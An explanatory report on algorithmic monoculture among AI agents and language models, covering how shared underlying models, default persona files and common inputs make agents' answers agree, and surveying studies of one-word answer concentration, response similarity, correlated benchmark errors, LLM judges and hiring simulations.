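# Shared base models and algorithmic monoculture in populations of AI agents

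## Why would agents that never met say the same things?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools so that it can act over many steps. Many agents run on the same language model, or on models trained in similar ways, so they can produce the same text and make the same choices without any contact. Researchers study the general problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

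On a forum where only agents post, a thousand of them might publish laments in one week about losing their memory between sessions, without having read each other's posts. There need not be a first author whom the rest copied, though an observer would look for one if the posters were people.

Complete isolation is an idealisation, but agents do write about losing their memory between sessions. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 361,605 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and quote an agent describing a memory that "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Where a sentence like that comes from depends on what goes into an agent.

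### What an agent consists of

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM-based agent as a language model plus software scaffolding, meaning tools, communication protocols and a memory that keeps context. The model takes in text and produces more text. The scaffolding assembles the input and acts on the output, for instance by editing a file or publishing a post.

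OpenClaw is the agent software behind most accounts on Moltbook. Many parts of an OpenClaw agent are plain text files that the owner can edit, listed on the documentation page *Agent runtime*. SOUL.md, the persona file, sets the agent's character and tone. IDENTITY.md holds a name, USER.md a profile of the owner, AGENTS.md the operating instructions and MEMORY.md the long-term memory. At the start of a new session, OpenClaw inserts these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before everything else. The owner chooses the underlying model (the finished language model that the agent calls) in the settings and can swap it without changing the files. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) relied on this separation in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and varied the persona file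 for some, the operating instructions for others and the underlying model for four.

Dube and colleagues measured the input that one representative agent's model receives each time it produces a post or comment. They measured it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Part of the input | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 9,600 |
| Descriptions of the tools | 8,000 |
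| Configuration files, including persona and memory | 3,430 |
| Record of the agent's dealings with the forum | 3,750 |
| The forum's own instructions to agents | 500 |
| History of the current session | 2,000 or more |
| A 200-token post to which the agent replies | 200 |

The first five rows add up to about 25,300 tokens, and the post the agent is replying to makes up less than 0.8% of the total. Token share is a poor measure of effect, since an agent told to answer a post will write about it however short it is. Still, very little of what the model receives comes from other agents, and much of the rest is the same for every agent on the same software. What an agent reads on the forum also drops out of the model's input after the current cycle unless the agent writes it to a memory file.

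### How a model picks its words

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes the probability that this token comes next, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe this procedure. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, and a single run draws one of them. Two agents on the same model that receive the same input draw from the same distribution, so their answers differ only by chance.

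Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Values below 1 shift probability towards likely tokens and values above 1 shift it towards unlikely ones, as slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain. Suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The top answer's probability rises to 0.97 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.59 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 1. For one-token answers like these, changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely.

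An owner who wants more variety can't always change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user requests. Parikh (2026) says in *The One-Word Census* that companies that host models don't apply the requested value uniformly.

### Influence, common input and common prior

Three different things can make agents' outputs alike, and they often work together.

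One agent influences another when its output changes the other's output. For example, one agent posts a lament about lost memory, and another reads it and then writes its own. This requires a channel between the two agents, and the first agent has to post before the second.

A common input is a text that many agents receive from an outside source, such as a news item they all comment on or a default file their owners never edited. OpenClaw's default persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, contains the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files *are* your memory." Another common input comes from the forum Moltbook, where, according to Dube and colleagues, agents fetch a file of instructions every 30 minutes to four hours that includes the advice to "upvote generously". A thousand agents that follow this advice will look like a warm community even if none has influenced another.

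A common prior is a similarity between agents' models. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities its model gives to the possible outputs before the agent has seen anything from other agents. Two agents that run on the same model have the same prior for the same input, and agents whose models were trained in similar ways may have similar priors.

Dube and colleagues attribute the memory laments to both the persona file and the model's prior. The file includes the premise that the agent starts each session without its past, but it contains no lament. A lament is a likely continuation because the model learned from a great deal of human writing about death, dependence and forgetting. A model with other habits could produce a joke from the same two lines. This account is based on inspecting the software and comparing it with the posts. That makes the default file a plausible cause, but it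 doesn't measure how many of the laments would disappear if those lines were removed.

Prompts with almost nothing in them give much cleaner evidence for a common prior. Parikh asked 105 language models to "pick a word", each time in a fresh conversation and without a system prompt, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". No model had seen another's answer or been given a persona file. The only input they shared was the request, which contains no hint of that word.

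An experimenter could remove these sources of agreement one at a time. Preventing agents from reading each other's posts stops them from influencing each other, giving them different files and news removes the common input, and running them on different underlying models weakens the common prior, provided the models really do differ. Someone who only reads a public forum can make none of these changes, and often doesn't know which model an account runs on.

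The term "base model" has two meanings. In the technical literature, and in Parikh, it means a model that has been trained on large amounts of text but has not yet gone through post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In looser usage, an agent's base model is whatever finished model the agent runs on, and this is the sense used in the title of this report. From here on, "underlying model" means the finished model an agent runs on, "pretrained model" means the model before post-training, and "copies" means agents that run on the same underlying model, whatever their instructions.

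### How often two isolated agents match

The usual measure of sameness is the agreement rate, the probability that two independently run agents give the same answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, define it from the two answer distributions. If one agent gives answers 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, and another gives them with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, then

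agreement rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

Each term is the chance that both agents land on that particular answer. For two copies with the same input the distributions are identical, and the formula becomes a sum of squares:

agreement rate of copies = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Copies with different persona files may have different distributions, so for them the first formula is the right one.

The model described earlier gives its three answers with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so two copies match with probability 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If a thousand isolated copies answer the prompt, about 800 will give the top answer, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 25 either way. Reports of "80% gave the same answer" and "66% agreement" can therefore both be correct for the same population, because the first figure is the share of agents that gave the modal (most common) answer and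 the second is the share of pairs that match.

Suppose a second model gives the same three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent on the first model and an agent on the second match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. That is lower than the 66% for two copies of the first model. But two copies of the second model match only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), so an agent on the second model is more likely to match an agent on the first than another copy of itself. The match rate depends on how much probability both agents put on the same answer. If the second model's probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so that the two models had different most likely answers, the match rate between them would drop to 17%.

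Mixing models therefore helps less than it might seem to when the models have the same most common answer. On a forum with 500 agents running each of the first two models, about 700 of the 1,000 agents would still give that answer.

These numbers depend a good deal on temperature. Copies of the first model match 94% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 43% at temperature 2.

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models 12 open questions, such as a request to name a city or a colour. They asked each question 50 times, with no reward for matching or differing. Copies of the same model gave matching answers 58% of the time on average, and pairs of different models 37%. People who answered the same questions matched 14% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues call this baseline similarity between models "primary algorithmic monoculture".

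All of these calculations assume that the two agents draw their answers independently, which is false if one influences the other. If the second of two copies sees the first one's answer, repeats it half of the time, and otherwise answers on its own, the match rate rises from 66% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 83%. Two isolated copies of a model that gives its top answer with probability 0.91, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, also match 83% of the time. Someone who sees only the match rate cannot tell whether one copy repeated the other's answer or the model favors its top answer more strongly.

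### Monoculture and the null model

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a uniform crop, and writers on computer security adopted the analogy. People were already worried about algorithms that screen job and loan applicants when *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzed the problem mathematically. In its model, two firms that share a more accurate ranking of applicants can end up with worse hires on average. In a population of agents, the shared algorithm is the underlying model.

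Calling a population a monoculture means claiming that its members agree more than expected, which requires a baseline. A null model provides one by specifying how much agreement would arise if there were no special dependence between the members. For the forum of laments, one natural null model is a set of isolated copies with the same files. If such copies would match 66% of the time, a 66% match rate on the forum is not evidence of influence.

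For questions that have right answers, the simplest null model uses only the two models' accuracy to predict how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, write this expected agreement as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of questions that the two models get right. Two models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the questions. Agreement above that level can come entirely from some questions being easier than others, even if the models don't depend on each other. Suppose that six questions in ten are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other four each model is right half of the time, independently of the other. Each model still scores 80%, but they agree on all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, which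 makes 80%, or 12 points more than the null model predicts.

A null model that allows for difficulty would have predicted this. But Jo and colleagues prove that a null model with enough allowances can reproduce any pattern of agreement, so no one could use it to detect a monoculture.

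## How alike are the answers of different models?

When a question has no right answer, two models can't agree merely because it was easy. For example, "oak" and "hornbeam" are equally good answers when someone asks for the name of a tree. Researchers still have to decide when two answers count as the same and how much agreement would be unremarkable. Most of the dispute about model similarity is about these two decisions.

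### One-word answers

Parikh's census put 96 prompts to 105 models. The models come from more than twenty developers and range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 5.5. One prompt is the request to "pick a word", which produced "serendipity" 46% of the time. The other 95 each ask for one member of a category, such as cheeses, dog breeds, philosophers, virtues or car brands. A typical prompt is "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh gave each model each prompt eight times, at a requested temperature of 1. A few models went out of service before Parikh enlarged the set of prompts, but the census still holds more than 78,000 valid answers.

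Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word after software removes capitalization and punctuation and merges plurals and spelling variants. Even by this strict test, "oak" makes up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word makes up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common answer makes up 58%. The models disagree most in categories with no obvious prototype, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", makes up only 23%.

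Two trees drawn at random from all the answers match at least 90% of the time (0.95²). Two free word choices match a little over 20% of the time, which is still high for a request that allows any English word.

The 87 models from major American and Chinese developers and from companies that serve businesses agree slightly more than the full set, so small or eccentric models don't cause the concentration. "Serendipity" accounts for 49% of these 87 models' free choices, compared with 28% for the remaining 18, which are mostly small open models and models that hobbyists have tuned for role-play and similar uses. The two groups have the same most common answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

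When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the same second choice as the others. Of the condiments other than "ketchup", 91% are "mustard". Of the inventors other than "Edison", 95% are "Tesla", and of the vegetables other than "carrot", 83% are "broccoli". Answers also cluster when the prompt asks for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 of the models, asking for "an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request, but 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

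The one-word limit might have forced models into stock answers, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and counted the first definite answer in each reply. In this comparison, oak's share was 94% with the limit and 95% without it, while the share for rose fell from 93% to 85%. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter with the limit, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common first answer without it, presumably because "van Gogh" is awkward to give as a single word.

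The wording of the question matters more. Diamond makes up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the wording is "a precious stone". In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four models for this kind of sensitivity on 4,442 questions. They asked each question 30 times in a plain form, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One version of the open model Olmo 3 7B chose the monarch every time in the plain form and in 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 73% of the time in the plain form but only 13% of the time in the scenarios.

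On average across the four models, 53% of the plain questions had one answer that made up more than 65% of the samples. Only about a quarter of these dominant answers persisted when the scenario changed. An answer counted as persisting if its share in the plain form multiplied by its share in the scenarios was more than 0.40.

That seriously limits what the census implies for agents, whose models rarely receive a bare question. Two agents that face the same choice in different contexts will probably match less often than the census figures suggest. Copies in the same new context may still agree, though. Vo and colleagues took one answer per scenario, which can't show whether copies would vary. A model that stops picking 42 when it has to choose a raffle ticket may pick some other number just as reliably.

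### How far a model departs from the rest

The pooled shares hide large differences between models. Parikh measures these with a score called answer-choice surprisal, which is high when a model gives answers that the others seldom give. For a single answer,

surprisal = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (N + V)]

where c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave to the prompt, and V is the number of different answers that anyone gave. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's overall score is the average over all of its answers, in bits. One extra bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

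Suppose the other models, asked to name a cheese, gave 124 answers (N = 124): 111 cheddars, 7 goudas and 6 bries. The model under test answers cheddar six times, gouda once and feta once. That makes four different cheeses in all (V = 4), so N + V = 128. Each cheddar scores −log₂(112/128), or about 0.2 bits. The gouda scores −log₂(8/128) = 4 bits, and the feta, which no other model named, scores −log₂(1/128) = 7 bits. The average over the eight answers is about 1.5 bits. A model that answered cheddar every time would average about 0.2 bits.

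In the census, scores range from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, while 27 of the 105 models gave no unique answers. Scores differ little by the developer's country, averaging 1.54 bits for models from the leading American labs and 1.59 for those from Chinese labs. Models that hobbyists or small companies tuned for particular personalities average 2.50.

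Because the score depends on which other models are in the census, Parikh recomputed it after removing each model's relatives from the comparison. The ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.993). The order of neighbouring models in the ranking means little, since the confidence intervals of their scores overlap.

A model can score high because it samples widely or because it consistently gives unusual answers. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits at the normal temperature but 0.94, the lowest score of any model, at a requested temperature of zero. Its most likely answers are conventional, and it looked original only because it sampled more widely. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, and much of its difference from other models was stable across runs. It named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs.

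For a population of copies these two habits have opposite consequences. A thousand copies of a model like WizardLM-2 will spread over many answers, while a thousand copies of Fable 5 will all say gouda. They would differ from the other models on the forum and still be identical to each other. (For 47 of the 105 models, including all the Claude models, requesting zero temperature had no visible effect.)

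Reasoning, the working text that some models produce before answering, makes answers more conventional. For the 25 models in which Parikh could switch reasoning off, the average score was 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 bits with it.

Models from the same developer also resemble each other somewhat more than the general agreement would explain. For each of the 93 models in the census that had another model from the same developer there, Parikh identified the model that shared the largest number of its unusual answers. In 56 cases that model came from the same developer, compared with about 43 expected from how often and how far each model strays from the common answers. But much of the similarity also exists between models from competing developers. The agreement rates that Ballestero and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

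### Longer answers

Agents mostly write prose, and two paragraphs are almost never identical, so researchers usually compare texts by turning each one into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers from a separate model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-duplicates and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

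In the best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto for a social media page or describing a line of iPhone cases. They chose 100 of these requests and sampled 50 responses to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models.

The study reports that models give similar responses both to their own earlier ones and to those of other models. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses from the whole collection. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from developers on different continents, reached 0.81, and both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

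Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many models had written them. They found about eight models on average, whereas all 50 responses would come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas.

Their most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 responses to two dimensions and plotted them. A large group of responses compared time to a river, and a smaller one compared it to a weaver.

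Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and also obtained responses from 43 of the original models. They had a language model read each response and record what it compared time to, instead of relying on the plot. In their own sample of 750 responses, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, while many other images, such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles, each appeared rarely. The shares overlap because some responses offered several metaphors. In the original responses, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, which wasn't the second most common image.

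This corrects the picture of two clusters, but it hardly makes the models look more varied, because a population in which nine responses in ten contain the same metaphor is closer to uniform than one split between two. The long tail also overstates the variety, since much of it comes from five models that tend to offer several metaphors per response. Of the 617 responses that gave only one, 85% used the river. The example is weaker evidence of similarity in general, because Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the internet, and found time among the least varied on most of their measures.

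Their objection to the similarity scores is more damaging. Randomly paired responses answer different requests, so they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Almost any two sensible responses to the same request will be more similar than a random pair. A better comparison is between responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

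Schaeffer and colleagues identified pairs of responses that express different ideas in two ways. When a language model sorted the responses by idea, the pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, the median was 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. A score of 0.8 therefore isn't enough to conclude that two responses express the same idea. The lowest similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues report, 0.71, is about the median for pairs with different ideas.

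Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 61.2% describes responses by the same model, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of many models. Any writing habits that all models share would also raise the similarity of the pairs with different ideas, making the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

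The count of eight models per group of 50 is just as hard to interpret. If responses didn't differ by model, a random group of 50 would contain about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between complete separation and complete mixing, and it isn't clear what number a diverse set of writers would produce.

Neither team measured how people respond to the same requests. This matters especially for the river, because people have compared time to a river for thousands of years. If 80% of human writers would also choose it, the models are only reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three requests, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most had come from language models.

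Versions of *Artificial Hivemind* differ on these points. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a passage in which the responses form "just two primary clusters". In another version, Jiang and colleagues describe "two visually prominent regions" in the plot and state that the random pairs serve only to show the scale and are not a matched baseline.

### What exact matching gains and loses

The census avoids the argument about similarity thresholds because it compares one-word answers. "Oak" and "oak" are the same answer, "oak" and "maple" are not, and writing style can't make two different trees count as a match. In a pilot for the census, Parikh had compared free-form answers using embeddings, and Ernie 4.5 ranked as the most unusual model. Inspection showed that this was because of the length and formatting of its answers. When it had to answer in one word, it ranked in the more conventional half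 of the models.

Exact matching can't measure similarity in most of what agents write. It can't detect that two essays make the same argument in the same order, or that two posts have the same tone. It also treats all different answers as equally different, so cheddar and gouda count as no more alike than two unrelated words. And most of the prompts ask for a member of a category, which often has a strong prototype. How concentrated models' answers are on "Name a tree" is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated they are when models are asked to comment on a news story.

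*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggests that comparing longer texts requires several measures. It uses 25, some of content and others of form. It finds that texts from current models are similar in overall meaning and broad features of language but differ in vocabulary, structure and how they address the reader. In a study with human judges, both content and form affected how similar two texts seemed. Embeddings of whole responses captured the content only partly and the form hardly at all. A high embedding similarity therefore doesn't show how much two posts share, and readers may still find two posts alike when their embedding similarity is low.

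### Compared with people and with the web

People also favour some answers over others, so Parikh compared the census with a set of norms from 2004, which records the word American undergraduates gave first when they listed members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that both cover. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, but only 31% of the students named it first. Some answers that were common among the students were rare among the models. For fruit, 14% of the students named orange first, compared with only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

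The clearest exception came when students and models were asked for a country. The United States was the answer of 66% of the students, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. People also agree when they share an input, which for these students was living in the United States.

Pooling eight answers from each model could exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a model may repeat itself while each person answers once. Parikh therefore also compared them using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers (the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied) was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

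The comparison isn't controlled, since the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave one word. But American undergraduates are a fairly uniform group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied even more.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models from 2024. For the statistics they used seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. They measured variety as the average distance between two respondents' answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings.

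| Test | Task | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for an object such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | As above | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | Write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

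This design deals with the main objection to *Artificial Hivemind*. People and models answered the same prompts, so any similarity that comes from the prompt affects both columns. Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the three tests and slightly lower on the other. So each model could look creative alone even though its answers overlapped with those of the other models.

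Some of the gap may come from how the answers are phrased. Restricting the Alternative Uses answers to single words halves the difference between models and people, from 0.28 to 0.14. The remaining gap can't be due to a shared way of constructing phrases, and the word-based tests show a gap too. Because some of their online participants might have used language models, Wenger and Kenett compared the human results with data collected before such models were widely available, and found broadly similar variety.

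A system prompt asking for bold and original answers, and offering $200 for the best score, raised the distance between the models' answers on the Alternative Uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. The answers of five Llama models, tested on a larger set of objects, were about as far apart (0.441) as those of the seven models from unrelated developers (0.445). With so few models, this comparison could easily have missed a modest family effect, but it would have shown a large one.

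For factual writing, a natural comparison is with what people would find on the web. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Software then broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If a model makes the claims in each group with relative frequencies p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, its diversity on the topic is

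D = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − p₃ ln p₃ − …)

This is a version of the effective number described above. With a hundred equally frequent claims, D is 100. With three claims at frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, D is 1.9, because one claim is much more frequent than the others.

Every model's answers were less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 effective claims to the web's 3,110, so the web was 18.7% more diverse. The true difference is at least this large, because the web pages were sampled less completely than the models' answers and a fuller sample would have included more rare claims. Letting models retrieve web pages before answering made their answers considerably more diverse. Large models gave less diverse answers than small ones, which Wright and colleagues suspect is because large models memorise more.

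These figures measure the range of claims a single model makes, not the overlap between models. Two models could each make 2,000 different claims about a topic and share all of them or none. But if most agents on a forum run on one model, the relevant measure is that model's range. Those agents would make a narrower range of claims than 40 web pages do, even if their owners phrased their requests in 200 different ways.

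### Whether models are becoming more alike

The evidence on change over time is mixed. Within the six largest model families in the census, newer releases tend to give more common answers. GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 bits of surprisal and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.24, and Google's Gemini models fell from 2.11 to as low as 1.13. The rank correlation between release order and surprisal is −0.27, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the newer releases include more small, fast models. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is indistinguishable from no trend.

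The trend also differed between model families. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too, with its score falling to 1.00 bits for Opus 4.5, but some later Claude models scored higher, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell, and two of its models that descend from the same pretrained model scored 1.61 and 3.23. Two agents can therefore share a pretrained model and still differ in how conventional they are, depending on their later training.

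By contrast, Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family they tested except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports that, among models released between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers have become more alike, but the answers of different models have not.

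These findings measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A newer model may have more knowledge and so make a wider range of claims across 200 differently worded requests, while its answer to any one of those requests becomes more predictable. For copies that receive the same input, this predictability matters more, and an increase in it would make them agree more often even if models from different developers were not becoming more alike.

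## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most exam questions because both get them right, so shared wrong answers are better evidence of similarity. A question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so two models that both miss it could easily give different wrong answers.

Suppose each question has four options, and a model that errs picks one of the three wrong ones at random. When two such models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. With ten options, they do so only a ninth of the time. If two models match much more often than this, something is making them favor the same wrong options.

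Two models may make the same mistake because of the question itself. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all errors and the other two attract 10% each, two models that choose independently and both err will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time. Most of the dispute about shared mistakes is over whether to treat that option's appeal as an ordinary property of the question or as a result of similar training.

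### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines over 350 models. Most of its data comes from two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. Stanford University runs one, called HELM. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs the other, where most questions have ten options.

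| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Expected match rate when both models err, if errors spread evenly | 33% | 12.7% |
| Actual match rate when both models err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of models above the expected rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Agreement this close suggests an undisclosed connection, so models with different brand names may be the same underneath.

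Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its match rate when the others stay fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where architectures are often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more on HELM. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a predicted match rate of about 74%, compared with 60% for two average models, while the corresponding increase on Hugging Face is about 5 points.

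The test itself could make accurate models appear to share more mistakes, even if models from different developers don't converge on the same mistakes as they improve. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, which may have more tempting wrong options. Errors in the answer key would also make good models appear to share mistakes, because those that gave the truly correct answer would all be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty between questions and treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

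Wrong options do seem to differ a lot in how tempting they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If they had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the choices. Its actual share varied from about that level to 100%, with no part of the range much more common than another. On some questions the models scattered, and on others all 37 chose the same wrong answer. (Those are also the questions whose answer keys most need checking.)

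Newer models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then any two failing models chose the same option less often than that on average.

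### Judges and employers

Shared mistakes distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and the tested model gets 70, with both right on 65 and both wrong on 15. The tested model gets credit whenever its answer matches the judge's, which includes the 65 questions and any where both give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers matched on a third of the 15, the model would score 70, which happens to be its true score. At the 60% match rate found on HELM, they match on nine, and the model scores 74.

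In the leaderboard data, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and some greatly overrated models from their own developer. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the bias toward a developer's own models, but that judge will still overrate models less accurate than itself.

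For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and defined a model's error as its score minus theirs. The errors of two average-quality models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

This number is hard to interpret because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the person rated a résumé too low, both models will appear to have rated it too high. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

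The hiring simulations that used these scores partly avoid this problem because some of their results don't depend on human ratings. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the firms used different models, around 20% got none. If all firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Using different models therefore prevents most of the exclusion in this setting, but far from all of it. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

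In another simulation, each of 30 firms hired one of 60 applicants, so monoculture could change who got a job but not how many people did. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose among them. But of the markets in which firms used models, this one was the worst at hiring the applicants people had rated highest. Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of the five companies. These models are more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

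Applying more widely also helped less under monoculture. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### Monoculture or its opposite

Equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose two models each classify 80 of 100 people correctly in a yes-or-no task. They could make the same 20 mistakes and never disagree, or have no mistakes in common and disagree about 40 people. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models are about equally accurate but make different predictions. Multiplicity leads to a different kind of unfairness from monoculture, in which a person rejected by one institution is rejected by all. With multiplicity, a person's outcome may depend on which of several equally good models an institution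 happened to choose.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models for both monoculture and multiplicity. They included open models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters and leading commercial models. Each model did six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The paper places current models between the two extremes. The models resembled each other, but a person was rarely rejected by every model. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

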